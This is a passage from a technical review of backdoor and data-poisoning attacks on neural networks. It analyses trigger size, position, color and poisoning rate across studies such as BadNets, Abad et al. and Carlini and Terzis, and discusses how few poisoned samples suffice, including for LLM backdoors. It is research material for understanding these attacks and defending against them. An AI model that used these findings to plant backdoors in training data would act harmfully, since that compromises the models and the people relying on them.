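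The Swedish network from the backdoored source scored 74.9% on clean signs, slightly better than the honest network's 72.7%. On stickered signs, it scored 61.6%, while the honest network scored 70.2%. The sticker therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for the backdoored network and 2.5 points for the honest one. On mandatory signs, the backdoored network lost 22.3 points and the honest one 4.8. On warning signs, the backdoored network lost 22.6 points and the honest one 17.3, so little of that loss comes from the backdoor.

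The sticker neurons also fired for stickered Swedish signs, as expected, because the user had kept the convolutional layers. But the weights that carry their signal onward are new and start at random values, and training on clean Swedish signs should change them little. When a sticker appears, the neurons probably send a strong signal through these largely untrained weights. This would explain why the backdoor survived only as a loss of accuracy, with no particular wrong answer. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes a later type of backdoor that does lead to a chosen class after transfer.

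### The strengthening factor and the 25%

Gu and colleagues reasoned that a louder signal from the sticker neurons would do more damage. They multiplied the input weights and biases of these neurons by a factor k before passing the network on. A neuron in this layer outputs ReLU(z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and for any positive k

ReLU(k·z) = k·ReLU(z)

so the neuron's output becomes exactly k times as large. They retrained a Swedish network for each value of k.

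| k | Clean Swedish signs (%) | Stickered Swedish signs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

Accuracy on stickered signs falls steeply, as predicted, which is further evidence that these neurons carry the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also falls at every step as the multiplier rises from 1 to 100. If the neurons' output were zero on clean images, multiplying it would change nothing, so at least some of the neurons must respond to ordinary Swedish signs. The claim that they fire "if and only if the sticker is present" is therefore too strong, at least outside the US data.

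Raising k above 50 hardly widens the gap in accuracy between clean and stickered signs, and mostly lowers accuracy on clean ones. The strengthened networks' accuracy on US signs is unknown, though a careful user might check it before adapting one. The attacker must be able to edit the weights directly, so the method doesn't work for someone who can only add pictures to the training data.

The abstract of the BadNets paper reports that accuracy drops by 25% on average when the trigger is present. This figure matches the gap between two networks on stickered signs at k = 20, the strengthening factor that Gu and colleagues single out. The honest Swedish network scores 70.2% on these signs and the backdoored one 45.1%, a gap of 25.1 percentage points. Without strengthening, the gap is 8.6 points. No difference between clean and stickered signs on a single network in the k = 20 table comes to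 25 points. Gu and colleagues say that k = 20 lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but by their own figures the drop is 4.4 points relative to the honest Swedish network and 6.6 points relative to the backdoored network before strengthening.

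## Size, position, color and poisoning rate tested on thousands of models

The digit and street-sign experiments show that a few triggers chosen in advance work, but they don't show whether smaller, darker or differently placed triggers would too. Abad and colleagues tested this by training about ten thousand backdoored models with different stamps and poisoning rates.

### The design of two sweeps

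Abad and colleagues tested square stamps in three sizes, five positions (the four corners and the middle) and three colors. They combined these with four poisoning rates, four network designs and three datasets, and repeated every training run five times, for a total of 3 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 10,800 models. Another 320 models, for two attacks that spread a faint trigger over the whole picture, bring the total to the 11,120 they report. This total includes green stamps on MNIST, although they write that they used green only on the two color datasets. Without those 1,200 models, the total is 9,920, of which 9,600 use stamps.

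Abad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes. They enlarged the images to 64, 128 and 224 pixels a side, respectively. Their largest stamp was 8% as wide as the image, or about 5 pixels on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on TinyImageNet.

All four networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Abad and colleagues then froze most of the weights, so further training could not change them. In ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, only the last layer and the batch-normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, kept training. These three networks could not learn a new filter for the stamp, unlike the digit network of Gu and colleagues, which seems to have done so. Their last layer had to detect the stamp from features that the existing filters produced.

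Truong, Jones and colleagues had already run a smaller sweep in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020). They also started from networks trained on ImageNet, but apparently retrained all the weights. They tested one stamp, a black square, and two triggers that cover the whole picture.

| | Abad and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the stamp | 4%, 6% or 8% of the picture's | 22 pixels, about 10% of a 224-pixel picture |
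| Position | four corners, middle | near the top left, or random |
| Color | black, white, green | black |
| Poisoned pictures | 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training set | usually 10% of the target class |
| Networks | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, VGG-19 | ResNet-50, NasNet, NasNet-Mobile |
| Data | MNIST, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | Flowers (five kinds), CIFAR-10 |

The two poisoning rates are not directly comparable. Truong and colleagues replaced a share of the target class with stamped pictures from other classes, so their 10% is only 1% of the whole training set on CIFAR-10 and between 1.7% and 2.5% on Flowers, depending on the target class.

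### Size

Size made the largest difference in the sweep by Abad and colleagues. With a black stamp in the bottom-right corner of CIFAR-10 images and a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate on ResNet rose from 40% to over 90% when the stamp's side grew from 6% to 8%. With a black stamp in the top-right corner, a larger size raised the success rate on GoogLeNet from about 10% to over 80%. On AlexNet, white stamps on MNIST had a success rate near 10% at sizes of 4% and 6%, and up to 80% at 8%. On these ten-class datasets, a success rate of 10% means that the attack failed.

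The jump between 6% and 8% is large for a stamp that grows by only two or three pixels a side on CIFAR-10, but the stamp's area grows by 78%, from 0.36% to 0.64% of the picture. A frozen network also has to detect the stamp with filters trained on ordinary photographs. The stamp may need to be slightly larger for its response to stand out from the rest of the picture in the features that reach the last layer.

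Koffas (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, a master's thesis by a later co-author of Abad, tested much larger stamps on CIFAR-10. His squares ran from 8×8 to 17×17 pixels on the original 32×32 pictures, or from 6% to 28% of the area. He used three networks and at most 100 stamped pictures. With only ten stamped pictures, 30 rounds of training and the stamp in the middle, his first network gave these success rates:

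| Stamp | Share of area | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 6% | 26.5% |
| 11×11 | 12% | 60.3% |
| 14×14 | 19% | 81.0% |
| 17×17 | 28% | 89.9% |

With 50 or more stamped pictures and enough training, the success rate was high for every stamp size. Larger stamps therefore helped mainly when the network was trained on few examples.

Koffas also tested shape and found that a 64-pixel stamp stretched into a line across the picture succeeded 70% to 76% of the time on average, depending on its position, compared with 61% to 64% for an 8×8 square. He attributes this to the number of places where a 3×3 filter touches the stamp, which he counts as 136 for the line and 100 for the square. The line's advantage shrank for larger stamps, as did the relative difference between these counts. A small stamp's strength therefore depends on its shape as well as its area. Abad and colleagues, who tested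 only squares, name shape as a gap in their study.

### Poisoning rate

Raising the poisoning rate generally raised the success rate in every network, but the effect was strong for small stamps and weak for large ones. For a 4% stamp in the middle of the picture, a higher poisoning rate could improve the attack drastically, while for an 8% stamp it hardly mattered. This is partly because an attack that already works on nearly every picture has little room to improve.

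TinyImageNet provides better evidence that more stamped pictures cannot always make up for a weak stamp. At a poisoning rate of 2%, 2,000 training pictures carry the stamp, compared with only 500 genuine pictures in the target class. Yet attacks with the stamp in a corner mostly had success rates near 0%. The network had plenty of stamped examples, so it probably could not pick up the stamp from its frozen features.

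The faint whole-picture triggers depended more on the poisoning rate. One, which adds a different invisible pattern to each picture, reached at most 50% attack success at a rate of 0.5% and 90% at 2%. The other, which slightly warps the picture, rose from 12% to 59%. The best stamps reached 99%.

Truong and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for one network, NasNet, and one target class, "truck". A black square at a random position needed more poisoned images than any other trigger they tried, and had only moderate success even at rates they consider impractically high. Accuracy on the poisoned validation images fell as the rate rose, which they attribute to the loss of genuine trucks from the training set.

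### Position

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the corners for stamps smaller than 8%. These stamps failed in the middle of the image, with a success rate of about 10%, in every network except AlexNet. Stamps of 8% worked about as well in the middle as in the corners.

Position probably matters because MNIST digits and most CIFAR-10 objects sit in the middle of the frame. A small stamp there lies among strokes, fur or wheels that already provide strong evidence for the true class, and the surrounding pixels vary between pictures. A corner usually contains plain background.

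On TinyImageNet, by contrast, all four networks resisted stamps in the corners, and the success rate rose sharply when the stamp was in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because TinyImageNet objects are often off-center. That could explain why a stamp in the middle is no worse than one elsewhere, but not why stamps in the corners fail.

The size of the enlarged pictures may also matter. ResNet and GoogLeNet end in a coarse grid of cells, each covering about 32 pixels a side, and average the grid before the last layer. This grid is 2×2 for the enlarged digits, 4×4 for CIFAR-10 and 7×7 for TinyImageNet. If a corner stamp registers mainly in one cell, it contributes a quarter of the average on MNIST, a sixteenth on CIFAR-10 and a forty-ninth on TinyImageNet. A stamp in the middle can reach more cells. This would explain why corner stamps were weak on TinyImageNet, but by the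 same reasoning the middle should also work better on CIFAR-10, where small stamps did worse in the middle. Perhaps overlap with the object is the main factor on small pictures and dilution in the average is the main factor on large ones, but the sweep does not separate the two.

Koffas found that the best position can change with the stamp's size, even for the same network and target class. In his first network, averaged over his training settings, an 8×8 square succeeded 61% of the time in the middle and 64% in either corner he tried. A 17×17 square succeeded 95% of the time in the middle and 87% in the corners. In ResNet-18, the middle was slightly better at every size.

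A trigger's position can matter even though a convolutional network applies each filter across the whole image, because the network has at least two ways to use location. Networks such as VGG and AlexNet pass the final feature grid to fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each cell. Most networks also pad the image's border with zeros, so filters respond differently near an edge than in the middle, and later layers can use that difference to detect the edge. Abad and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks sometimes exploit a feature's absolute position.

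Truong and colleagues support this more directly, because they trained models with the same black square at a fixed and at a random position. The table gives the average success rate over all target classes, in percent.

| Network | Flowers, fixed | Flowers, random | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 64 | 74 | 61 |
| NasNet | 65 | 58 | 74 | 53 |
| NasNet-Mobile | 33 | 15 | 67 | 43 |

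The fixed position did better than the random one in all six comparisons, by 7 to 24 points. If a network ignored location, a fixed position would help only because a random square sometimes lands on the object. Location can also matter after training. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that shifting the trigger by two or three pixels at test time cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%.

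### Color

White stamps in the corners of MNIST pictures worked, but black ones had low success rates. In most pictures, a black stamp in the corner changes no pixels, because the empty margin around a digit is usually about nine pixels wide after enlargement and the largest stamp is only five. The network then trains on ordinary digits with wrong labels, and at test time a stamped digit is identical to a clean one, so no network design could learn the backdoor from these pictures. This is a more basic problem than the one Abad and colleagues describe, which is that MNIST contains so many black pixels that the network cannot recognize a black stamp as a feature.

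Black and white stamps in the middle of a digit both needed a side of 8% to have much effect. A black stamp there differs from the strokes and a white one from the background, but the pixels around the stamp vary from digit to digit.

On CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet learned small white stamps more easily than small black ones. With a 4% stamp and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack's success rate was about 10% for a black stamp in the top-right corner and almost 90% for a white stamp in the bottom-left corner. Small white stamps also did better than small black ones when both were in the top-right corner.

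The third color was a medium green that Abad and colleagues drew at random to avoid the extremes of black and white. On TinyImageNet, it was the most effective color for stamps in the middle of the image, and the only one that could lift an 8% corner stamp to a success rate of about 40%. A flat square of this green is probably rarer in photographs than shadows or bright skies, which could make it easier to tell from ordinary content. The sweep includes only one such color, so green itself may not be special. Abad and colleagues conclude that no color or position is best for every dataset and network.

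### Architecture and frozen layers

VGG was usually the easiest network to backdoor, especially on CIFAR-10, where the attack had its highest success rate on VGG even when only 0.5% of the training data was poisoned. ResNet and GoogLeNet caught up as the poisoning rate rose. AlexNet was the hardest. When Abad and colleagues froze its layers as they had for the other networks, the attack's success rate was nearly 0%, so they unfroze more layers until the attack began to work. Even then, the success rate was rarely high, except with stamps in the middle of CIFAR-10 images, where the attack did poorly on the other networks.

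They believe that larger networks are more vulnerable because they have more room to store extra patterns. VGG, the largest of the four, fits this view, and so does NasNet-Mobile, a small network that was the most resistant to the black square in Truong's tests on Flowers. But AlexNet was the hardest of the four to backdoor, although it has about nine times as many weights as GoogLeNet. Frozen weights can't store new patterns, and AlexNet also had by far the most weights free to change. Abad and colleagues retrained its three fully connected layers, which hold about 55 million weights, while VGG had only about 50,000 trainable weights on the ten-class data.

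Another possible explanation is the filters in each network's first layer. VGG's are 3×3 pixels and move one pixel at a time. Those of ResNet and GoogLeNet are 7×7 and move two pixels, and AlexNet's are 11×11 and move four. A 5×5 stamp can fill a 3×3 filter but covers only a fifth of an 11×11 one. The order of filter sizes matches the order in which the networks became vulnerable to the backdoor, and the difference would also explain why AlexNet depended so heavily on the stamp's size. Abad and colleagues did not test this. They suspect AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random signals during training and sit in a different place than VGG's, but are not certain.

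They also report that a backdoor is easier to plant when a network trains from scratch, but their sweep includes no such network. They base this claim on AlexNet, where the backdoor's success rate rose as they unfroze more layers. They describe the unfreezing inconsistently, saying in one place that they retrained only the fully connected layers and in another that they also unfroze part of the convolutional layers. On TinyImageNet, the extra unfreezing lowered AlexNet's accuracy on clean pictures from about 46% to 22%, so its backdoor results there come from a poor classifier.

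Being free to build its own filters probably helps a network learn a stamp, but it does not guarantee a strong attack. Truong and colleagues used a black square that covered more area than any stamp of Abad and colleagues, and they replaced about 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Their success rates in the fixed position were only between 67% and 74%, while frozen ResNet exceeded 90% with a smaller stamp at the same poisoning rate. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training schedules and different ResNets, and ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of only 74% in the older study.

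### Source and target classes

Truong and colleagues also compared stamped pictures from a single class with the same number of stamped pictures from all classes other than the target. With the black square on Flowers, the single-source attack succeeded 54% of the time on ResNet-50, 37% on NasNet and 13% on NasNet-Mobile. The many-source attack succeeded 72%, 71% and 35% of the time on the same models.

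They suggest that the network learns the stamp better when it appears on many kinds of picture that all get the same label. If every stamped picture shows a tulip, the network can fit the new label by using the stamp together with features of the tulip, whereas it has to rely on the stamp if the pictures have nothing else in common. The test may exaggerate the difference, though. Their description suggests that the stamped test pictures came from all classes except the target, so a network that had learned to relabel only stamped tulips would score badly.

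The choice of target class had little effect on clean accuracy but also significantly affected the success rate. Results varied even between experiments that should have matched. ResNet-50 with the same black square on Flowers averaged 72%, 75% and 82% in three experiments, the last of which used its own training settings. Gaps of less than about ten points between two settings in this study are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

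### Loss of clean accuracy

Most of the backdoors reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly. The table gives the average loss across all stamps, in percentage points, that Abad and colleagues measured at their highest poisoning rate, 2%.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 2.06 |
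| VGG-19 | gain of 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The loss in accuracy generally grew with the poisoning rate, but it exceeded one point only for ResNet on TinyImageNet. ResNet was the most accurate network on that dataset, at 84%, and Abad and colleagues conjecture that the loss is greater for strong models and large datasets. One case out of twelve is weak evidence for this, since GoogLeNet and VGG lost only about 0.3 points on the same dataset.

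Failed attacks may account for some of the loss in clean accuracy. When a network can't detect the stamp, the poisoned pictures are just mislabeled pictures, and fitting them pulls the network away from the correct answers. On TinyImageNet, networks failed to detect most corner stamps. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) find the same relation in theory and in a ResNet-18, where clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger. Poisoned pictures with a strong mark are easy to fit, so they interfere less with the clean ones. Abad and colleagues average over weak and strong stamps, and these averages do not show whether this happened in their networks.

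In the older sweep, the choice of trigger barely affected clean accuracy, and Truong and colleagues concluded that performance alone would not reveal a poisoned model.

### Does size matter more than the poisoning rate?

One of Abad and colleagues' two main findings is that stamp size affects attack success more than poisoning rate does. They base this on their plots, where a larger stamp often turned a failed attack into a successful one and a higher poisoning rate did so less often. They did not calculate how much of the variation in success each factor explains.

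Stamp size and poisoning rate have no common unit, so any comparison between them depends on the ranges tested. The comparison here is fair in the sense that the stamp's area and the poisoning rate both quadruple across the sweep. The stamp's side doubles from 4% to 8%, and the rate rises from 0.5% to 2%.

The theory of Flynn and colleagues gives an idea of what to expect from such a comparison. They study a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixels and separates two classes, with poisoned pictures that carry an added pattern of strength α. They hold the strength at test time fixed, but when it equals the strength in training, as in Abad's sweep, their formulas for the squared loss combine into a simple one for the average score of a stamped picture:

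score = (S − a) / (S + b), where S = k · φ · α² · g

The model predicts the target class when the score is positive. φ is the poisoning rate, and g is larger when clean images vary little in the direction of the trigger. The numbers a, b and k are positive, depend on the clean data and the training settings, and hardly change while φ is small. Without a trigger, S is zero and the score is negative. As S grows, the score becomes positive once S exceeds a, then continues to rise toward 1.

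For a stamp that changes n pixels by an amount c each, α² is n·c², so S is proportional to the product of the poisoning rate, the area n, the squared contrast c², and g. This product accounts for most of the effects in the sweep. A black stamp on a black border has zero contrast, so S is zero at any poisoning rate. A white stamp in the same place has full contrast, and g is large because clean pictures never vary there.

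In this formula, quadrupling the area has the same effect as quadrupling the rate if g stays the same. For a uniform patch on photographs, g probably shrinks as the patch grows, because large smooth areas of light and dark are common there. The linear theory therefore predicts that size matters about as much as the rate, or a little less. Abad and colleagues found that size matters more, which suggests that its advantage comes from the networks. Frozen filters that barely respond to a 4% square would produce this advantage, because a network learns nothing from extra copies of a stamp it cannot detect.

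The range of poisoning rates that Abad and colleagues tested also makes size look more important relative to rate. Even at their lowest rate, 0.5%, a CIFAR-10 network is trained on 250 stamped pictures. In the experiments by Koffas, the rate mattered a great deal below about 50 stamped pictures, so it would probably have looked more important if Abad and colleagues had tested rates that low. Their finding holds for small squares, mostly frozen networks and rates between 0.5% and 2%, and may not hold outside those conditions.

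Newer experiments suggest that larger triggers help only up to a certain size. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested stamps from 1×1 to 96×96 pixels on a program that learns to drive by imitating recorded actions. The attack stopped improving at about 5×5, whether 5% or 20% of the frames labeled "gas" were poisoned. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes an attack on models that sort pictures into groups without labels. A 50×50 patch cut accuracy on triggered pictures to 73.3%, compared with 89.0% for a clean model, while a 40×40 patch left it at 82.9% and a 60×60 patch at 79.4%. The paper's explanation is that an oversized patch disturbs the picture's content and no longer works as a compact cue. Neither experiment used an ordinary image classifier, so they are weak evidence against the findings of Abad and colleagues,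 whose stamps were probably too small to reach such a limit.

At the other extreme, *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned pictures, finds that no attack does well when the trigger and the poisoning rate are both small. It measures a trigger's size by the total change to the pixels, much like α in the linear theory. When the trigger shrank below a certain size at a fixed poisoning rate, every attack tested struggled to keep a high success rate.

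Flynn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2×2 corner trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%. Their main result was that the success rate peaked at a moderate training strength and then declined. This is consistent with the results above because they kept the trigger at a fixed strength of 0.5 at test time. A network trained on a very strong trigger needs only a small weight on it to fit the poisoned pictures, and that small weight is not enough when the trigger is weaker at test time. Abad and colleagues used the same stamp in training and testing, so their larger stamps did not have this problem.

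## How few stamped images are enough

Abad and colleagues never stamped less than 0.5% of the training pictures. In a collection of 400 million web pictures, that would be two million, far more than an outsider could easily add. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tried shares 10 to 200 times smaller, with a type of model trained on pictures and captions from the web.

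### A classifier trained on captions

The best-known model of this type is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding and one that turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training, which uses a method called contrastive learning, adjusts both networks so that a picture's embedding has a large inner product with the embedding of its own caption and a small one with those of other captions. The inner product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

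To use the model as a classifier, a developer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and computes its embedding. The model's answer for a picture x is then

the class i with the largest ⟨g(tᵢ), f(x)⟩

where f is the picture network, g is the text network and tᵢ is the description of class i. This is a zero-shot classifier, because it needs no labeled pictures of the classes. A developer who does have labeled pictures can instead train a small linear classifier on their embeddings, known as a linear probe.

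Models trained on pairs of pictures and captions have no labels for an attacker to change, but the attacker can use false captions instead. Carlini and Terzis stamped a checkerboard patch on many different pictures and paired each with a caption that mentions the target class. Training could fit such a pair by changing the caption's embedding instead of the picture's, which would not help the attacker. To make this less likely, they used many different captions, since it is simpler for the model to change how it embeds stamped pictures than how it embeds every caption.

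Poisoning a small share of a training set scraped from the web is a realistic threat because nobody reviews the data. Training on raw web pictures avoids the expense of labeling by hand, which came to an estimated several million dollars for ImageNet. An attacker needs no inside access, since anyone can post a captioned picture online. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned pictures, for about $60. That share is about 40,000 pictures. The $60 covers getting them into the data and does not guarantee a working backdoor.

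### 300 pictures in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained their models on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned web images. Their patch covered 16×16 pixels in the upper left corner of a 224×224 image, or 0.5% of its area. The table gives their main poisoning rates as numbers of images.

| Share of the training set | Stamped pictures |
|---|---|
| 0.0025% | 75 |
| 0.005% | 150 |
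| 0.01% | 300 |
| 0.05% | 1,500 |

They measured how often the attack succeeded at the three higher poisoning rates, with 32 models for each. (Their text gives the lowest of the three as 0.0005%, or 15 pictures, but their plot starts at 150.) With 300 stamped pictures, the attack succeeded 50% of the time against zero-shot classifiers. Many earlier attacks succeeded 90% of the time or more, but a random guess among the 1,000 ImageNet classes would pick the target class 0.1% of the time. None of the backdoored models had significantly lower accuracy on clean pictures.

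The linear probe sometimes resisted the backdoor when the zero-shot classifier did not, and Carlini and Terzis do not explain why. One possible reason is that the attack moves the embeddings of stamped pictures toward those of the target class's captions, while the probe learns each class from picture embeddings, which may lie elsewhere.

An attacker who wants the model to misclassify only one picture needs even fewer poisoned images. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when three of the three million training images were copies of that picture with false captions. The model only has to memorize a single picture, whereas a backdoor has to work on pictures the model has never seen.

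Measuring success rates took about 10,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, so Carlini and Terzis used a cheaper measure for their finer comparisons:

z = (average similarity of two stamped pictures − average similarity of two clean pictures) / spread of the clean similarities

Similarity is the inner product of two embeddings. In a model trained with 300 poisoned pictures, it was typically 0.1 for clean pairs and 0.78 for stamped pairs, which the paper describes as a gap of five standard deviations. (The paper's printed z-score formula divides by the variance, but the reported values fit the standard deviation.) A high z-score means that the model embeds all stamped pictures alike, but not necessarily near the target class, so it is only a proxy for the success rate.

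They varied the patch size, using 75 stamped images and training eight models per size. A 2×2 patch failed, but a 4×4 patch, which covers only 0.03% of the image, began to work. The z-score rose with patch size up to 16×16, then showed no clear gain and perhaps declined at 32×32. The smallest stamps in the sweep by Abad and colleagues often failed, although they had five times the area of the 4×4 patch. All the weights were trained in the patch-size experiment, which supports the suspicion that frozen filters were part of the reason small stamps failed in Abad and colleagues' sweep.

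Seventy-five stamped images are close to the minimum. With the patch always in the same corner, they gave a z-score of 2.5, about half the score reached with more images. With the patch at random positions, the score was near zero. Above 300 images, random positions worked better than a fixed one.

### Fifty pictures in a face recognizer

Carlini and Terzis's attack uses 300 poisoned images in three million, or 0.01%, while they write that attacks on ordinary classifiers need about 1% of the training data. The 1% comes from attacks that keep labels correct, and their own captions are false, so a fairer comparison is with Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that around 50 mislabeled pictures are enough. Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people and pasted a pair of sunglasses onto faces as the trigger. With 57 poisoned pictures, the recognizer identified about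 90% of the faces with these glasses as the target person. The 57 pictures are 0.0095% of the data, almost the same share as in Carlini and Terzis's attack.

The poisoned share is much larger within the target class. An average person in this set has about 470 pictures, so 57 poisoned ones add 12%. Chen and colleagues also drew 90 pictures of each person for every pass through the data, to balance frequent and rare faces. If the target person had only 100 genuine pictures, more than a third of the pictures drawn under that name would have been poisoned.

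The figure of 50 also depends on the trigger. Sunglasses cover a large part of a face. Thin black-framed glasses worked much less well when Chen and colleagues blended them faintly into the training pictures. With 57 pictures, even the large version of the frames had a success rate of only 7%, and it took 577 pictures to get every pattern they tried above 90%. Retraining only the last layer of an already trained network also raised the number needed. The sunglasses then took 115 pictures to reach a success rate of 86% and 230 to reach 93%. Fifty pictures therefore seem to be enough for a conspicuous trigger and a network that trains all its weights, and a few hundred seem to be enough in the less favorable cases they tested.

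### Attacks that keep the labels correct

A false label makes a poisoned picture easier to spot, but it also helps the network learn the trigger. When a stamped frog is labeled "airplane", only the stamp predicts that label, whereas the network gains little by using the stamp on a real airplane because the rest of the picture already predicts the label.

Two attacks deal with this by leaving the patch out of the training data. They change each pixel in pictures of the target class by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see, and the patch appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor.

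Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, assumed that the victim downloads a trained network and retrains only its last layer. They altered pictures of the target class so that the network's internal features for them resembled those of a stamped picture from another class. The retrained layer learns to assign such features to the target class. In tests on pairs of ImageNet classes, they added 100 altered pictures to 800 ordinary ones of the target class. Stamping a 30×30 pixel patch, under 2% of the area, on pictures of the other class could then lower accuracy on them from 98% to 40%. The altered pictures were 11% of the target class and about 6% of all training data, several hundred times the share that Carlini and Terzis needed.

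This approach fails when the victim trains a network from scratch, because the attacker no longer knows which features it will develop. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, measured an average success rate of about 4% for it in that setting, and about the same for another attack that keeps labels correct. Their own method alters the pictures so that training on them changes the weights in roughly the direction that stamped, mislabeled pictures would. It gave these results for one source class and one target class on CIFAR-10:

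| Altered pictures | Share of all pictures | Share of the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.7% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.8% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.5% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 8% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.3% |

In Koffas's experiments on the same dataset, 50 mislabeled pictures with a visible stamp were enough for a high success rate, although the stamps were large. An attacker therefore seems to need about ten times as many pictures if they are correctly labeled.

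On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues altered 0.05% of the pictures, about 640 of 1.28 million, and reached success rates of 44% and 41% on two networks. If all the altered pictures came from the target class, as in their main setup, they made up about half of that class.

### Share or number?

An attacker who needs to stamp 0.01% of the training images has to place 300 in a set of three million and 40,000 in a set of 400 million. If success depends on the number of stamped images rather than their share of the data, 300 might be enough for both sets, and collecting more data would not protect against the attack.

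Carlini and Terzis varied the size of the training set while keeping the number of stamped pictures fixed. With 300 stamped pictures, the attack's z-score stayed about the same as the training set grew from 50,000 pictures to three million, though their share of the set fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, the z-score stayed high up to one million pictures, then dropped at two and three million. They conclude that adding clean data doesn't weaken the attack as long as the model has seen enough stamped pictures.

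Their results fit a minimum share of stamped pictures equally well. The attack worked at 0.0075% (75 in a million) and at every higher share, and it weakened at 0.004% and below. That was the only change in success, and it came when the share fell but the number of stamped pictures stayed the same. Their attacks on single pictures don't support a minimum number over a minimum share either. Fifteen poisoned pictures in a different set of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time, half as often as three in three million, although the two sets may differ in other ways.

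Language models provide better evidence that a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked in every size of model with 250 poisoned documents and in none with 100. The 100 documents were about 0.0014% of the smallest model's training text, while the 250 were 0.00016% of the largest model's. Since the attack failed at a share nearly nine times as large as one at which it succeeded, a fixed minimum share cannot explain the results.

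Souly and colleagues tested only language models, and the recent evidence on models that handle pictures is less direct. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) covers attacks on CLIP-style models in which the trigger is in the text. Its experiments kept the share of poisoned examples fixed while the dataset grew. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples and then leveled off, so it did not depend on the share alone. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) covers attacks on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. Several image triggers did poorly when 1% of the data for its final training stage was poisoned, but all of them worked reliably at about 5%. This shows that very low rates are not always enough, but it doesn't separate the effect of the rate from that of the number of poisoned examples, since both increased together.

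### Why a rare mark is cheap to learn

If clean pictures never contain the stamp, the network can give the stamp a large weight without making mistakes on them, no matter how few stamped pictures it is trained on.

If k of n training pictures carry the stamp and training runs through the data E times, the network sees a stamped picture k·E times, whatever the size of the dataset. Making n ten times as large leaves a tenth as many stamped pictures in each batch but gives ten times as many batches. With 300 stamped pictures and the 30 passes that Carlini and Terzis used, the network sees a stamped picture 9,000 times. If its association of the stamp with the target label did not weaken between these encounters, only the number of stamped pictures and the length of training would matter.

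But the backdoor may weaken during training. Many training programs shrink all weights slightly at every step, and updates on clean pictures can overwrite what the network learned from stamped ones. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024. With 75 stamped pictures in three million, only about one batch in 39 contains a stamp, compared with one in ten for 300. Weakening between stamped batches could explain why 75 pictures stopped being enough in the largest sets. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors.

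Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. For a linear classifier, the example has to lie at a distance r along the direction of the trigger, where

r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here R is the largest length of a clean example, τ is an upper limit on how closely any clean example aligns with the trigger's direction, and C is the weight of the training errors relative to a penalty on large weights. If clean examples overlap with the trigger, τ is positive and r must grow with n. If they don't overlap, as with the dark corner of the handwritten digit images, τ can be zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which does not contain n.

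By the same reasoning, k identical examples with no such overlap need k·r² > 1/C, so their number matters and their share does not. This assumes that C stays fixed as the dataset grows, as it does when training minimizes the sum of the errors. Many training programs instead minimize the average error plus a fixed penalty λ. This makes C equal to 1/(λn), and the condition becomes

(k/n) · r² > λ

The share of stamped images matters again here, multiplied by the squared strength of the trigger, as in the formula from Flynn and colleagues. So at least for linear models, the answer depends on how strongly training limits the weights as the data grow.

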